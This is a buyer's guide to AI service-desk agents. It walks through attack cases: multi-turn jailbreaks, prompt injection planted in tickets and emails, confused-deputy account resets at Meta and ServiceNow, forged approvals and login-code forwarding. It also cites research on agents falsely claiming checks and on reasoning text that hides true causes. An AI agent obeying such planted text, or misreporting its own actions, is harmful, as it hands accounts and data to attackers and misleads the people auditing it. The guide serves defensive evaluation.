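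The result also depends on who scores the conversation. In ADVERSA, three AI judges rated each answer from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). All three agreed on the four clearly successful attacks but differed over borderline answers, especially over whether a refusal was hard or soft. On a service desk, an answer that refuses the reset but confirms the manager's name could be one of these borderline cases.

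AI judges can also miss clear failures. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared two AI judges with the record of payments that agents had made in a simulated bank. One judge found 99.1% of the unauthorised payments, while the other missed 35.6% of them. A vendor that relied on the second judge would have reported about two-thirds of the true number of failures.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger simulation, with 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. One model played a scammer and another an ordinary person, for up to ten turns. Human annotators verified the outcomes. The scams succeeded in only 4.1 to 5.4% of conversations, depending on the language, and the intended victim recognised them in about a third. When conversations broke down, it was mostly because a model's safety rules interrupted the role-play.

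But between 30 and 41% of conversations ended with no clear result, after more than nine turns on average. A vendor could count these as blocked attacks and claim a block rate of about 95%. Many ended only because the test stopped at ten turns, and a real scammer could have continued. Vendors should report unresolved conversations separately.

The researchers say that their success rates don't measure the vulnerability of real systems. The victims had no tools, and the study left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to play the scammer. Buyers can learn more from how the victims resisted. They often asked for verification, delayed, or refused to move the conversation to another channel, and a harness can enforce all three.

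### Persistence or repetition

Some research suggests that long attacks succeed mainly because they give the attacker more chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% with one message and 86% within five turns, and attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to adapt and build up gradually. But if an attacker made five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time, so we can't tell from these two figures alone whether the conversation helped.

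*SEMA-Auto* (2026) also argues that testers who count a success on any of N turns should compare the result with N separate attempts, so it counts only the last turn. That is a reasonable way to compare attack methods, but an MSP should count every turn, because a refusal on turn ten doesn't undo a password reset on turn four.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attack methods in *MT-JailBench* and found that their ranking changed substantially once every method had the same number of turns and retries. Changing the judge also altered the results. Repeated tries with one fixed strategy could do about as well as elaborate ways of inventing new strategies. Each try was a whole conversation, so this finding doesn't show that single messages would do as well.

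The best test with a tool-using agent comes from Uchibeke, who collected 4,371 attacks that people had written to win prizes by making a payment agent break its rules, and replayed them on 14 newer models. Each trial sent either the attacker's final message alone or the full sequence. At the levels where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, and with no separate authorisation check, the final messages produced ten unauthorised payments and the full sequences produced 130 in a similar number of trials.

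Of the 130, 111 came from one trick, in which the attacker forged a record to suggest that the agent had already verified the recipient, so this is weaker evidence for the danger of long conversations than it looks. Without that trick, the totals are nine and 19. Half of all the unauthorised payments traced back to two of the original attack sessions. A vendor could therefore have a high multi-turn failure rate because of a single flaw that it can fix quickly, so a buyer should ask for results by type of attack. Uchibeke's company sells authorisation software, but it has no obvious interest in playing down the danger of long conversations. A more serious limit is that replayed messages can't adapt to a new model's answers, so the test probably underestimates what a live attacker could do.

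The best evidence on the other side is the experiment in which attackers without their history won none of 36 battles. All attackers got the same number of attempts, so repetition can't explain the difference. But the experiment covered only three scenarios, and the successful attackers had the checker's feedback, only part of which a real attacker would get.

These views lead to different tests. If attacks succeed mainly through repetition, a vendor can test with many low-effort, independent attempts and rely heavily on limiting how many an attacker gets. If learning from the agent's answers also helps attackers, that test will underestimate the risk, and the vendor needs to test with attackers who read those answers. A buyer doesn't have to decide which view is right in general, because a tester can measure both effects on the product itself.

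Suppose a tester has 60 dummy accounts and spends 15 messages on each, in three different ways, restoring the accounts in between. These results are invented:

| How the tester uses the 15 messages | Accounts with an improper reset (of 60) |
|---|---|
| 15 fresh sessions, without reading the answers | 6 |
| 15 fresh sessions, learning from each answer | 17 |
| One conversation of 15 turns | 9 |

Here the attacker seems to learn a great deal from the agent's answers. The vendor should check what the agent's refusals reveal and limit attempts across sessions. A vendor that tested only long conversations would have reported nine. But an attacker can choose the method, so the buyer should judge this agent on the 17.

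### Linking separate attempts

An attack spread over several tickets or channels is the hardest to test because each part may be harmless by itself. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) created 26 such attacks and mixed them with ordinary work. Three detectors, all using the same AI model, then looked for the attacks. Another model reworded the sessions that had revealed them, to try to make each session look harmless to the detector that read one session at a time, but kept details such as web addresses and file names unchanged.

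| What the detector reads | Attacks caught (of 26) | Caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on honest work that resembles an attack (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full log at once | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 messages that a ranking program rates most important | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The first detector's performance fell partly because the rewording targeted it. More worryingly, the detector with the full log did just as badly, even though that log contained every piece of every attack. In six cases it missed an attack that was still visible in a single session, apparently because so much routine-looking work surrounded the attack. So "our AI reviews all conversations" is a weak answer from a vendor, even if it's true.

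The test was small and synthetic, and Azarafrooz works for a security company, Intrinsec AI. According to the study, a reviewing model can itself be manipulated by prompt injection. An attacker might end with a message calling the earlier requests an authorised drill, a claim the reviewer cannot check.

These attacks are easier to catch at a service desk because many of them end with a change to a particular account. Ordinary software can monitor that account without interpreting the conversation. It could hold any reset requested within a week of a phone number change, or any second reset on the same day. If Clorox's description of events is accurate, the second rule would have stopped the attacker's later requests on the first day.

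The count has to be kept for each account that a request would change, not for each sender, because an attacker can get a new email address or browser session for free. It also has to be shared across every channel, because if the chat agent and the telephone desk keep separate counts, an attacker who reaches the limit on one can move to the other.

An attacker who tries each account only once will get past these rules. The remaining clues may be a shared callback number or nearly identical messages at different tenants. Only the MSP or the vendor can look for them, provided their contracts let them compare tenants' data.

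These rules will also catch honest people, such as an employee who has just replaced a lost phone. Worse, an attacker could fail the identity check on purpose to block a director's resets before an important meeting. A hold should therefore send the request to a technician and leave the employee's existing login unchanged.

### Four questions for the vendor

The buyer can ask, "How often do attacks succeed, by turn and by attempt?" A strong answer gives the rates for each important action after one, five and 15 tries, with long conversations and fresh sessions in separate columns. It also states the limit on turns and how many conversations ended without a result. "We passed our multi-turn tests" is a weak answer. The buyer can ask for full transcripts of the three longest failed attacks and check that the attacker was still trying at the end. If the vendor says it has fixed a flaw, the buyer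 should ask how many times it reran the attack. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the unchanged model, only 67% of the replays worked, so one failed rerun is weak evidence that a flaw has been fixed.

When asked "What resets when someone closes the chat?", the vendor should be able to list what disappears and what stays. Ideally, the conversation text disappears, while failed checks, holds and recent contact changes stay attached to the account. "Every session starts fresh" is a weak answer because attackers would get unlimited attempts. "The agent remembers everything" is also weak because the agent may retain whatever an attacker planted. The buyer can easily check this in a test tenant by failing the identity check twice in one chat, failing again in a new chat from a different device, and seeing whether the system counts three failures or one.

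"How would you notice that several requests belong to one attack?" A good vendor names the signals it uses, the channels they cover, who receives the alert and how many alerts are false. Logging every conversation only lets someone investigate afterwards. The buyer can test detection by staging the phone number, manager's name and password requests from three different senders over several days and checking whether anyone gets an alert before the password changes.

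"When does the agent stop, and what does the technician see?" The harness should end the attempt after a fixed number of failed checks. Conversation length alone is a poor trigger, since a confused but honest employee may need 20 messages. "The agent escalates when its confidence is low" is a weak answer, because a successful false story makes the agent confident.

The handover needs as much care as the limit. If the model writes the summary, it may pass on the attacker's claims as facts. A technician who reads "finance director locked out, urgent" may then assume the agent has already checked who is asking. In a strong design, the harness adds its own line to the ticket, such as "identity check failed three times", and the technician has to complete a separate check before resetting anything. The buyer should ask to see a recent ticket that was handed over this way.

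## Questions about permissions and identity checks

Limits on failed attempts and careful handovers make an agent harder to fool, but some attacks will still succeed. So a buyer also has to ask what the agent can do once it has been fooled. That depends on its tools, the permissions it uses and the checks that run outside the model. A buyer can usually get firmer answers about these than about the model.

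### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker doesn't have. The term dates from the 1980s, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*. A service-desk agent fits this description well, since it can change the payroll clerk's password in the directory for a stranger who couldn't do so directly.

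*Confused Deputies in Slack* (Beede) describes a month of authorised attacks on two AI assistants in real use, one for IT and security. The assistants acted through service accounts (accounts that belong to software instead of a person) with broad permissions, when they should have been limited to what the employee asking was allowed to do. One assistant posted a phishing message to a channel that reached all staff.

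Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the requester's rights. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are different because they are "inherently confusable". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no such separation.

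He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. Training and filters make it less likely, but he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it. For an agent with tools, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If that risk is too high even after other safeguards, he suggests the job may not suit a language model.

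The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone. Its brief recommends enforcing limits on tools and actions outside the model's reasoning, where no message can override them.

### How Meta's recovery tool sent reset links to strangers

A case from Instagram shows what happens when such a limit is missing. People who had lost access to their accounts could ask Meta's AI-assisted tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool should have rejected any email address that didn't belong to the account, but because of a bug in "a separate code path", it didn't check whether the address matched.

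An attacker could therefore name someone else's account, supply a new address and receive the reset link there. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication. Anyone who got in may have had access to direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta says it doesn't know what anyone viewed.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that occurred on 17 April 2026 and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. In its letter, Meta treats its Nebraska figure of 37 as an upper bound, because some people who reset a password through the tool and then logged in may have been the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek notes that the total could be smaller for the same reason.

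On the day it identified the attacks, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had issued through the faulty path. It then required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. Meta also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Press reports differ on some details. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates an emergency fix to 29 May and the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. It also says attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, which Meta's letter contradicts. Meta's version is probably more reliable here, because the company has the account records and was writing to a regulator. The late March date is compatible with the Maine filing, since people may have discussed the method before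 anyone used it successfully.

### What each diagnosis would have a buyer ask

Meta said the tool "functioned as intended". The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) called the incident a prompt injection attack. The Decoder, drawing on The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, did too, and also described a confused deputy problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, thought the incident "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection.

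Willison seems right about the label. The attackers openly asked a recovery tool to recover an account, which was its job, so they didn't need to disguise an instruction as data. But "confused deputy" does fit, because the tool had a power its users lacked and used it for people who hadn't proved their identity.

A buyer who accepted that injection was the cause would ask how often an attacker can manipulate the model and how the vendor has trained or filtered it. The vendor might have excellent figures and still have the same flaw, because the attackers' requests looked much like those from honest users who were locked out.

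Meta's diagnosis suggests better questions for a buyer to ask. Which software compares the address with the account? Does every route to a password reset go through that check? When did someone last test each route with the wrong address? A vendor that can answer these has probably looked for the flaw that Meta missed. But "functioned as intended" is too favorable a description of a recovery tool that gave accounts to strangers, and a buyer shouldn't stop investigating because a vendor says it.

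The Decoder also reports that the chatbot sent an eight-digit confirmation code to the attacker's own email address, so entering the code proved only that the attacker could read that email. "We verify users with a one-time code" is therefore a weak answer unless the vendor also explains where the code goes and who can change that destination.

### Instructions planted in tickets and emails

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker can reach the agent without talking to it. Someone with more permissions than the attacker asks the agent for something harmless, and the agent comes across the attacker's text while doing it.

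Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow's service-desk software in 2025. He created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's and, as that user, filed a ticket with instructions planted in its description. An administrator then had an agent work on the ticket. The agent passed part of the job to a second agent that could edit records, and the second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket. In other trials, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in all these trials.

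The attack worked because the agents had the administrator's permissions. By default, they used the rights of the person who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told Costello that this was intended and clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), Costello called it "expected behavior" under certain default settings. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but ServiceNow's reply leaves little doubt about how the agents behaved.

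Attackers can use email in much the same way. A researcher named Sharbat sent a series of messages to a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the agent emailed him the contents of a customer database. In SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, he says such agents often filter their inputs and outputs but have "no filter between the LLM and its tools". According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a set of notes on the research, this injection attack no longer works and earned an $8,000 reward.

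*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes more attacks of this type. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, earned over $50,000 in a few weekends by reporting flaws in companies' support agents. One technique targets agents that monitor a shared support inbox. The attacker emails an instruction, which the agent remembers, and then requests a password reset for an account that the company holds with another service. When the login code arrives in the inbox, the agent forwards it to the attacker. This is a risk for an MSP if an agent monitors the support address it uses to register for other services. The article doesn't give the number of agents tested, so it shows that these flaws exist in real products but not how common they are.

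Attachments and images are risky for the same reason, because the agent may read text in them that a technician never sees.

The Frontier Model Forum borrows the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: reaching private data, reading untrusted content and sending messages out. Most service-desk agents need all three for their normal work. One remedy is to divide the job so that no agent has all three. For example, one agent could read the ticket and choose a category and priority from fixed lists, while a second agent sees only those choices and uses the tools. If the first agent wrote a free-text summary instead, it could pass on an instruction planted in the ticket.

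This rule is mainly about stolen data. An agent with no access to private records could still reset a password for a stranger, since that takes only untrusted content and a reset tool. So a vendor that has dealt with the trifecta still needs to explain how its agent handles account changes.

The brief also describes a stricter design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. On a service desk, this software could block the sending of a login code to a phone number that came from a ticket. The block would work even if the model didn't recognise the attack, but somebody has to write the rule, and a missing rule would leave a gap like Meta's.

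### Proof of identity

An identity check in software protects a password reset only if the proof is tied to that exact request. Suppose a clerk asks for a reset and confirms the request on a phone she registered last year. The identity system sends the reset tool a signed result that names the clerk, her account, the action and the time. The tool refuses any call that doesn't match all four.

All four details are needed. If the result shows only that someone in the chat has passed a check, the clerk could verify herself and then ask for the finance director's password. If the result has no time limit, an attacker who gets into an old session could reuse it.

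The check can also fail because the evidence is poor. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta's tool apparently relied in part on the user's location, which attackers faked with a VPN. Some attackers reportedly passed a video selfie check with AI-generated clips made from the victims' public photos. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found agents that accepted an email's sender address as proof of identity, although senders can forge it. Phone systems that identify callers by number have the same weakness.

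In another case, two parts of a system read the same email address differently. The attacker passed the check under their own identity, but the account lookup returned the victim's data. The harness can avoid this by taking the account identifier from the identity system and never from text in the conversation.

A strong identity check on resets is useless if the agent will change the registered phone number without one. The buyer should ask that the agent require the same proof of identity, or stronger proof, before it changes any details that later checks depend on.

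### Whose permissions apply

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. Suppose an MSP has 50 tenants, each with 200 employees, including ten administrators. An agent with a single credential that covers every tenant can reset 10,000 passwords. Limiting the credential to one tenant reduces that to 200, and excluding administrators reduces it to 190. If the reset tool also requires a matching identity proof, a fooled agent can reset only the account of the person who passed the check.

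Many vendors say that the agent "inherits the user's permissions". The ServiceNow test shows why this isn't enough. David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Let P(x) be the set of actions that person x may perform. When an administrator asks an agent to read an employee's ticket, the agent should have at most:

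P(administrator) ∩ P(employee)

This rule limits the agent to actions that both it and the user whose text it is processing may perform. Costello's low-privileged user couldn't read the confidential ticket, so under it the agent couldn't have read the ticket either while working on that user's text.

Applied strictly, the rule would make a service desk almost unusable. A stranger who emails has no permissions, so the agent couldn't even assign the message a category. The locked-out clerk also has no permissions until she proves who she is. A vendor therefore has to let the agent take a few harmless actions in response to anyone's message and require proof of identity for the rest. The vendor needs to choose those harmless actions carefully, because closing a security alert can help an attacker as much as opening an account.

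The Frontier Model Forum lists identity management for agents as an unsolved problem because the usual login standards assume predictable software and one authenticated party. An agent's request involves at least two parties, the agent and the person it acts for, and sometimes a third who wrote the ticket.

Least privilege also fails if an agent with few permissions can call one with more. By default, ServiceNow put agents that shared a chat channel on one team and let them find each other, often without customers realising. AppOmni recommends separate teams with only the agents needed for each task. A buyer should add up the permissions of every agent that the vendor's agent can reach.

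### Credentials and tenant separation

Costello also found a more serious ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2025-12420. New connections for outside AI agents relied on a fixed secret, which AppOmni reports was the same in every customer's system. Anyone who had the secret could give an employee's email address, and the system would treat them as that employee without asking for a password or a second factor. An attacker could then use an AI agent to create an administrator account.

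ServiceNow had also given every customer the same powerful example agent with the same identifier, so the attack would have needed little adjustment between customers. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and removed the agent. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

These customers had separate systems, but the same key worked on all of them. "Every customer has their own instance" is therefore a weak answer to a question about tenant separation. The vendor should be able to list everything tenants share, including secrets, memory, help articles and any agent that manages other agents. It should also be able to explain why none of these can authorise a change in another tenant.

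A credential that expires after a few minutes is much less useful to a thief than a fixed one. What the Frontier Model Forum calls adaptive least privilege goes further by giving the agent a permission for one task and revoking it immediately afterwards. The Forum considers this approach promising but notes that it makes recurring jobs less convenient.

Short-lived credentials don't help much against deception, because a fooled agent can get a new one by asking. The software that issues credentials therefore has to check the identity proof itself.

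Removing access can fail too. Beede found that one assistant could still reach GitHub, a code storage service, after a user had explicitly disconnected it. ITPro advises customers to have a tested way to revoke their MSP's access, and the same test should cover the agent. The buyer can disconnect the agent during a task and record when it last acted successfully.

### Human approval

AppOmni recommends that a person approve each step when an agent can edit records or send email. Such approval would probably have stopped AppOmni's own attack, if the administrator had noticed that the agent, asked to categorise one ticket, was trying to copy another.

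People get used to approving requests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they may click through without reading, which creates an "illusion of oversight". Suppose a technician receives 150 approval requests a day and has time to read only a fifth properly. If the technician catches 90% of the hostile requests in that fifth and none in the rest, the approval step stops only 18% of attacks. If the harness sends only the 15 riskiest requests and the technician reads them all, the approval step stops 90% of the attacks among those 15. Software must then guard against attacks in the other 135.

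Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that show a person a normal request but give the agent a different message, so even an attentive approver can be reviewing the wrong content. They also describe a forged conversation that looked like an earlier approval from the company's own staff and led an agent to grant a $4,200 refund.

The approval screen should therefore show the result of the identity check and what the tool will do, such as "change the login phone number for this account in this tenant". As in a handover to a technician, these facts should come from the harness, not the model's summary.

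Settings can also remove the approval step. ServiceNow has an option that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. It is off by default, but a buyer should find out who can turn such an option on and whether anyone would notice.

Approval records show how well people are reviewing. If technicians approved 3,000 requests last month in a median of two seconds and rejected none, they probably weren't reading them. An MSP can measure this directly by adding a few harmless but clearly improper requests to the queue and counting how many technicians approve.

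### Actions that can be undone

Occasional mistakes are easier to accept if the MSP can reverse them, but reversing a change to an account doesn't undo what an attacker did in the meantime.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | Set a new one and end all open sessions | Data the attacker read or copied |
| Change a login phone number | Restore the old number | Other accounts the attacker recovered with codes sent to the new one |
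| Grant an administrator role | Remove the role | New accounts or access the attacker created |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Lost working time, or a missed alert |
| Send an email from the support address | Warn the recipients | Passwords people have already entered on a fake page |

Ending open sessions is easy to forget. On many systems, an attacker who is already logged in can stay logged in after the password changes.

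Delaying a change often works better than offering a way to undo it. If a new phone number takes effect after 24 hours and the employee gets a warning at the old number, she can stop the change before it does any harm. Employees whose phones have just broken will need a supervised exception.

Attackers can target an agent's undo function. If an agent can re-enable a stolen account after disabling it, an attacker may ask it to do so by falsely claiming the lockout was a mistake. Reversing a security action should require at least as much proof as any other change to the account.

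### What to ask the vendor

Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recommends listing every action a chatbot can perform, because each one needs its own check. Using that list, the buyer should first ask, "Which actions remain impossible even if the model is fully persuaded?"

A strong answer goes through the actions one by one and names the component that blocks each. For example, the reset tool rejects calls without a valid identity proof, and the directory doesn't let the agent's credential change administrators or reach other tenants. "Our model is trained to refuse that" is a weak answer because the question assumes the model's training has already failed. "A human approves everything" is better, but the strength of that safeguard depends on what the human sees and how many requests arrive.

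The buyer can check the answer with a test that bypasses the model. While the buyer watches, an engineer uses the agent's own credential to send tool calls directly to a test tenant. For six tools, the engineer could try five faults each: no identity proof, an expired proof, another person's proof, an administrator's account and an account in another tenant. All 30 calls should fail. Software with fixed rules normally gives the same answer every time, so the buyer can learn more from these 30 calls than from hundreds of conversations with the model. But the calls cover only the routes that someone thought to test, so the engineer should repeat them for each way into the system, including email and the telephone desk.

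| Next question | Strong answer | Weak answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What proves identity, and does every route to the action check it? | One check inside the tool, using only details already on file | "We send a code" | Supply an unregistered address through each route |
| Whose permissions apply when the agent reads someone else's text? | Only actions that both the requester and the author may perform, plus a short list of harmless ones | "It inherits the user's permissions" | Plant a harmless instruction in a basic user's ticket and have an administrator ask for a summary |
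| Which other agents can it call? | A fixed list, with the permissions of each | "Our agents work together as needed" | Inspect the settings and one trace that involves two agents |
| How long do credentials last, and who can revoke them? | Minutes, for one task in one tenant, and the customer can cut them off | "We store them in an encrypted vault" | Revoke access during a task and time the last successful action |
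| What do tenants share? | A complete list, with nothing on it that can authorise a change | "You get your own instance" | Try one test tenant's credential on another |
| What does the approver see, and how often do approvers say no? | Facts from the tool call, a rejection rate and results from planted requests | "There's always a human in the loop" | Read last month's approval records |
| Which actions can't you undo? | A short list, each with a delay or a second approver | "We log everything" | Ask the vendor to reverse a test reset, including open sessions |

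Even if a vendor cannot name any action that its agent cannot take, the MSP can still impose some limits, because the customer's directory controls what the agent's credential may do. The MSP could start by letting the agent only read tickets and suggest replies, then allow one type of change at a time, after checking that direct tool calls for that change fail when they should. Human technicians can keep handling administrator accounts until the vendor has a better answer.

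## Questions about logs

Eventually, an employee will tell the MSP that an agent made a change to her account that she didn't request. The MSP will need records to find out what happened. Most systems keep some, but their makers usually had human administrators in mind, so the records omit much of what an investigator needs to know about an agent.

### Why an ordinary audit log isn't enough

When an agent resets a password, the customer's directory typically logs a line like "service account X reset the password of user Y at 02:14". The line is useful because the directory wrote it independently of the agent. But the directory has no access to the conversation, so the line can't show who asked for the reset or why the agent granted it.

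An MSP can ask a technician why he made a change, and he might remember the call that prompted it. An agent uses the same service account for every request, so the account name in a log doesn't show which request led to a change. There is also little point in asking the agent afterwards. The model has no memory of the event unless the harness supplies one, so it will write a plausible explanation from whatever text it is given at the time of the question.

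*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditability" for the property that lets people determine whether a system complied with its rules and who is responsible if it didn't. An agent can follow every rule and still not be auditable.

### What a usable trace holds

| Record | What it should include | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The channel, the claimed identity, and the identity system's result | Who asked, and what proved it |
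| Messages | Both sides of the conversation, in order and with times | Whether someone lied to or pressed the agent |
| Retrieved text | Each ticket, email or article the model received, with its source and author | Whether planted text could have caused the action |
| Versions | The model that answered, the agent's version and its instructions | Whether a change to the product explains the behaviour |
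| Tool calls | The arguments, the result and the credential used | What the agent actually did |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what their screen showed | Whether a person had a fair chance to stop it |
| Refusals | Each request or tool call that failed a check, and which component blocked it | How often people attack, and what stops them |
| Identifiers | The conversation, ticket, tool call and directory event numbers | Which records in different systems belong together |

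*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, sorts these records by level of detail. A record of each whole run supports only a coarse audit. Records of each tool call and its parameters support safety enforcement. Records of each token (a word fragment that the model processes) are the most detailed and the most expensive. An MSP needs a record of every tool call that changes something, but doesn't need records of each token.

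Identifiers are harder to track when one agent calls another. *NovaFabric* (2026), which compares record-keeping systems for agents, notes that the system in *Auditable Agents* only partly recovers the chain of who delegated an action to whom. In the ServiceNow attack, that chain ran from an administrator through two agents. A trace of the second agent alone would not have included the ticket that the instruction came from.

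### A disputed reset, rebuilt twice

Here is an invented example. The payroll clerk can't log in on Wednesday morning. The directory's log shows that the agent's service account reset her password at 02:14, when she says she was asleep. With a full trace, an investigator can rebuild the night in six steps:

1. At 02:09, someone who wasn't signed in opened a chat, gave the clerk's name and claimed to have forgotten the password. The trace holds the messages, the network address and a conversation number.
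2. At 02:11, the identity system sent a code to the clerk's registered phone, and the visitor typed it correctly. The trace holds the system's signed result but not the code.
3. The harness gave the model the tenant's rules, a help article and the clerk's last ticket. The trace holds all three, and none of them contains an instruction to reset anything.
4. At 02:13, the model called the reset tool with the clerk's account and the identity result. The trace names the model and the version of its instructions.
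5. The tool accepted the result, and the directory changed the password at 02:14. The tenant's rules didn't require human approval for an ordinary account.
6. The investigator opens the clerk's last ticket. On the previous Friday, someone had emailed a request to change her phone number, and a technician had done so without checking who was asking.

The agent worked as designed on Wednesday, and the mistake was made by a person on Friday. The MSP now knows to restore the old phone number before it gives the clerk a new password, since otherwise the attacker can ask for another reset. It also knows to look for other phone numbers that technicians changed after an email.

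Now suppose that the MSP has only the directory's line and the agent's closing note on the ticket, "User verified by code. Password reset."

| Question | Full trace | Thin log |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A visitor who wasn't signed in, with a network address to investigate | Unknown |
| What proved their identity? | A code sent to a phone number that was five days old | A code, according to the agent |
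| Did the tool check the proof? | Yes | Unknown |
| Could planted text have caused the reset? | There was none in the material the model received | Possibly |
| Which model and instructions was the agent using? | Both are on record | Unknown, so nobody can repeat the request under the same conditions |
| Did a person approve it? | No, and the rules didn't require it | Unknown |
| Where was the mistake? | In Friday's phone number change | Anywhere |

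The thin log is consistent with at least four explanations. The clerk may have asked for the reset and forgotten, a stranger may have manipulated the model into skipping the check, a planted instruction may have triggered the reset, or the harness may have picked the wrong account. An MSP that guesses the second will ask the vendor for a model that is harder to manipulate, but the attacker's phone will still receive the clerk's codes.

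Real traces can be much harder to read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods found the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that even when software displays every event, human reviewers must still work out which ones bear on a particular conclusion. Their tool links each claim to the actions that support it. A password reset has far fewer steps than the technical projects they studied, but a vendor should still be able to show how someone would find the important step.

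### Why the tools should keep the record

The agent's note about the code happened to be true, but the agent could have written it without doing any check, since agents under attack often claim to have done things they didn't do. A log made of the agent's own summaries will contain such false claims, and anyone who can influence the conversation can influence the log.

The software that carries out an action should therefore record it. A good tool layer logs the arguments before each call and the result afterwards. If the second entry is missing, the investigator knows that something failed in between. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for someone waiting for a password to notice. When ordinary logs were missing, they could recover only some of the relevant information.

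The MSP can then compare the traces with the directory's own log. Suppose the directory's log shows 412 resets by the agent's account in a month, and 409 of them have a matching trace. For the other three, either the logging failed or someone else used the agent's credential. If a trace shows a successful reset that isn't in the directory's log, the tool reported a reset that never happened. This comparison only works if the agent has an account that no person or other program uses.

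### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a vendor may offer that text as the explanation for an action. The text can be convincing, but current research gives little reason to treat it as proof of why the agent acted.

According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), earlier experiments show that models can leave out the true causes of their decisions and give plausible reasons instead, and it is still hard to predict when they will. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that the problem varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one reviewed study, models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but the researchers tested only one kind of misleading hint on one exam benchmark.

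*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the claim that a model's reasoning text reflects what the model computed from the claim that a monitor can detect the target behaviour. A vendor could easily confuse the two. In a case study of hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In a study of security vulnerabilities, the researchers found relevant information inside the models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common category, even when it had the correct answer for comparison. So a vendor that uses reasoning text to raise alerts needs to show that the alerts work, and even if they do, that wouldn't prove that the text explains why the agent acted.

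An investigator can use the agent's reasoning as a lead. If it mentions a manager's approval, the approval record will show whether there was one. But a suspicious sentence in the ticket may have caused the action even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. A better test is to rerun the saved request with and without the sentence, using dummy tools. If the agent asks for the reset in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the difference. The rerun requires the complete input and the same model version.

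Repeatable behaviour isn't necessarily correct, however. *NovaFabric* cites research on financial agents that found no detectable correlation between how consistent and how accurate the agents' decisions were.

### Secrets, cost and retention

A complete set of service-desk traces also contains sensitive information, because employees type passwords into chat windows, mention illnesses, and attach screenshots that show more than they meant to share. Someone who stole an MSP's traces could learn enough to impersonate many of its customers' staff.

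The harness should replace passwords and login codes with a label such as "code entered, correct" before it stores anything. But too much redaction destroys evidence. For example, a filter that deletes every message containing a name will also delete the attacker's story. It is better to record the facts about each action in a log that investigators can search and keep for a long time, and to put the full messages and documents in a more restricted store and delete them sooner.

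Cost is a weaker reason for keeping sparse logs than it may seem, because text takes up little storage. An agent that handles 10,000 tickets a month and calls the model six times per ticket, with 50 kilobytes of text per call, would produce 3 gigabytes of text a month. Screenshots and call recordings would add a lot more, and log-search services charge more than plain storage.

Some operators save money by keeping only a random sample of traces. An attack can take several conversations, like the three calls Clorox describes from the first day. If a vendor keeps one conversation in ten, the chance that it kept all three is one in a thousand. A sample is fine for measuring response times, but the vendor should keep every trace that contains an account change or a refusal.

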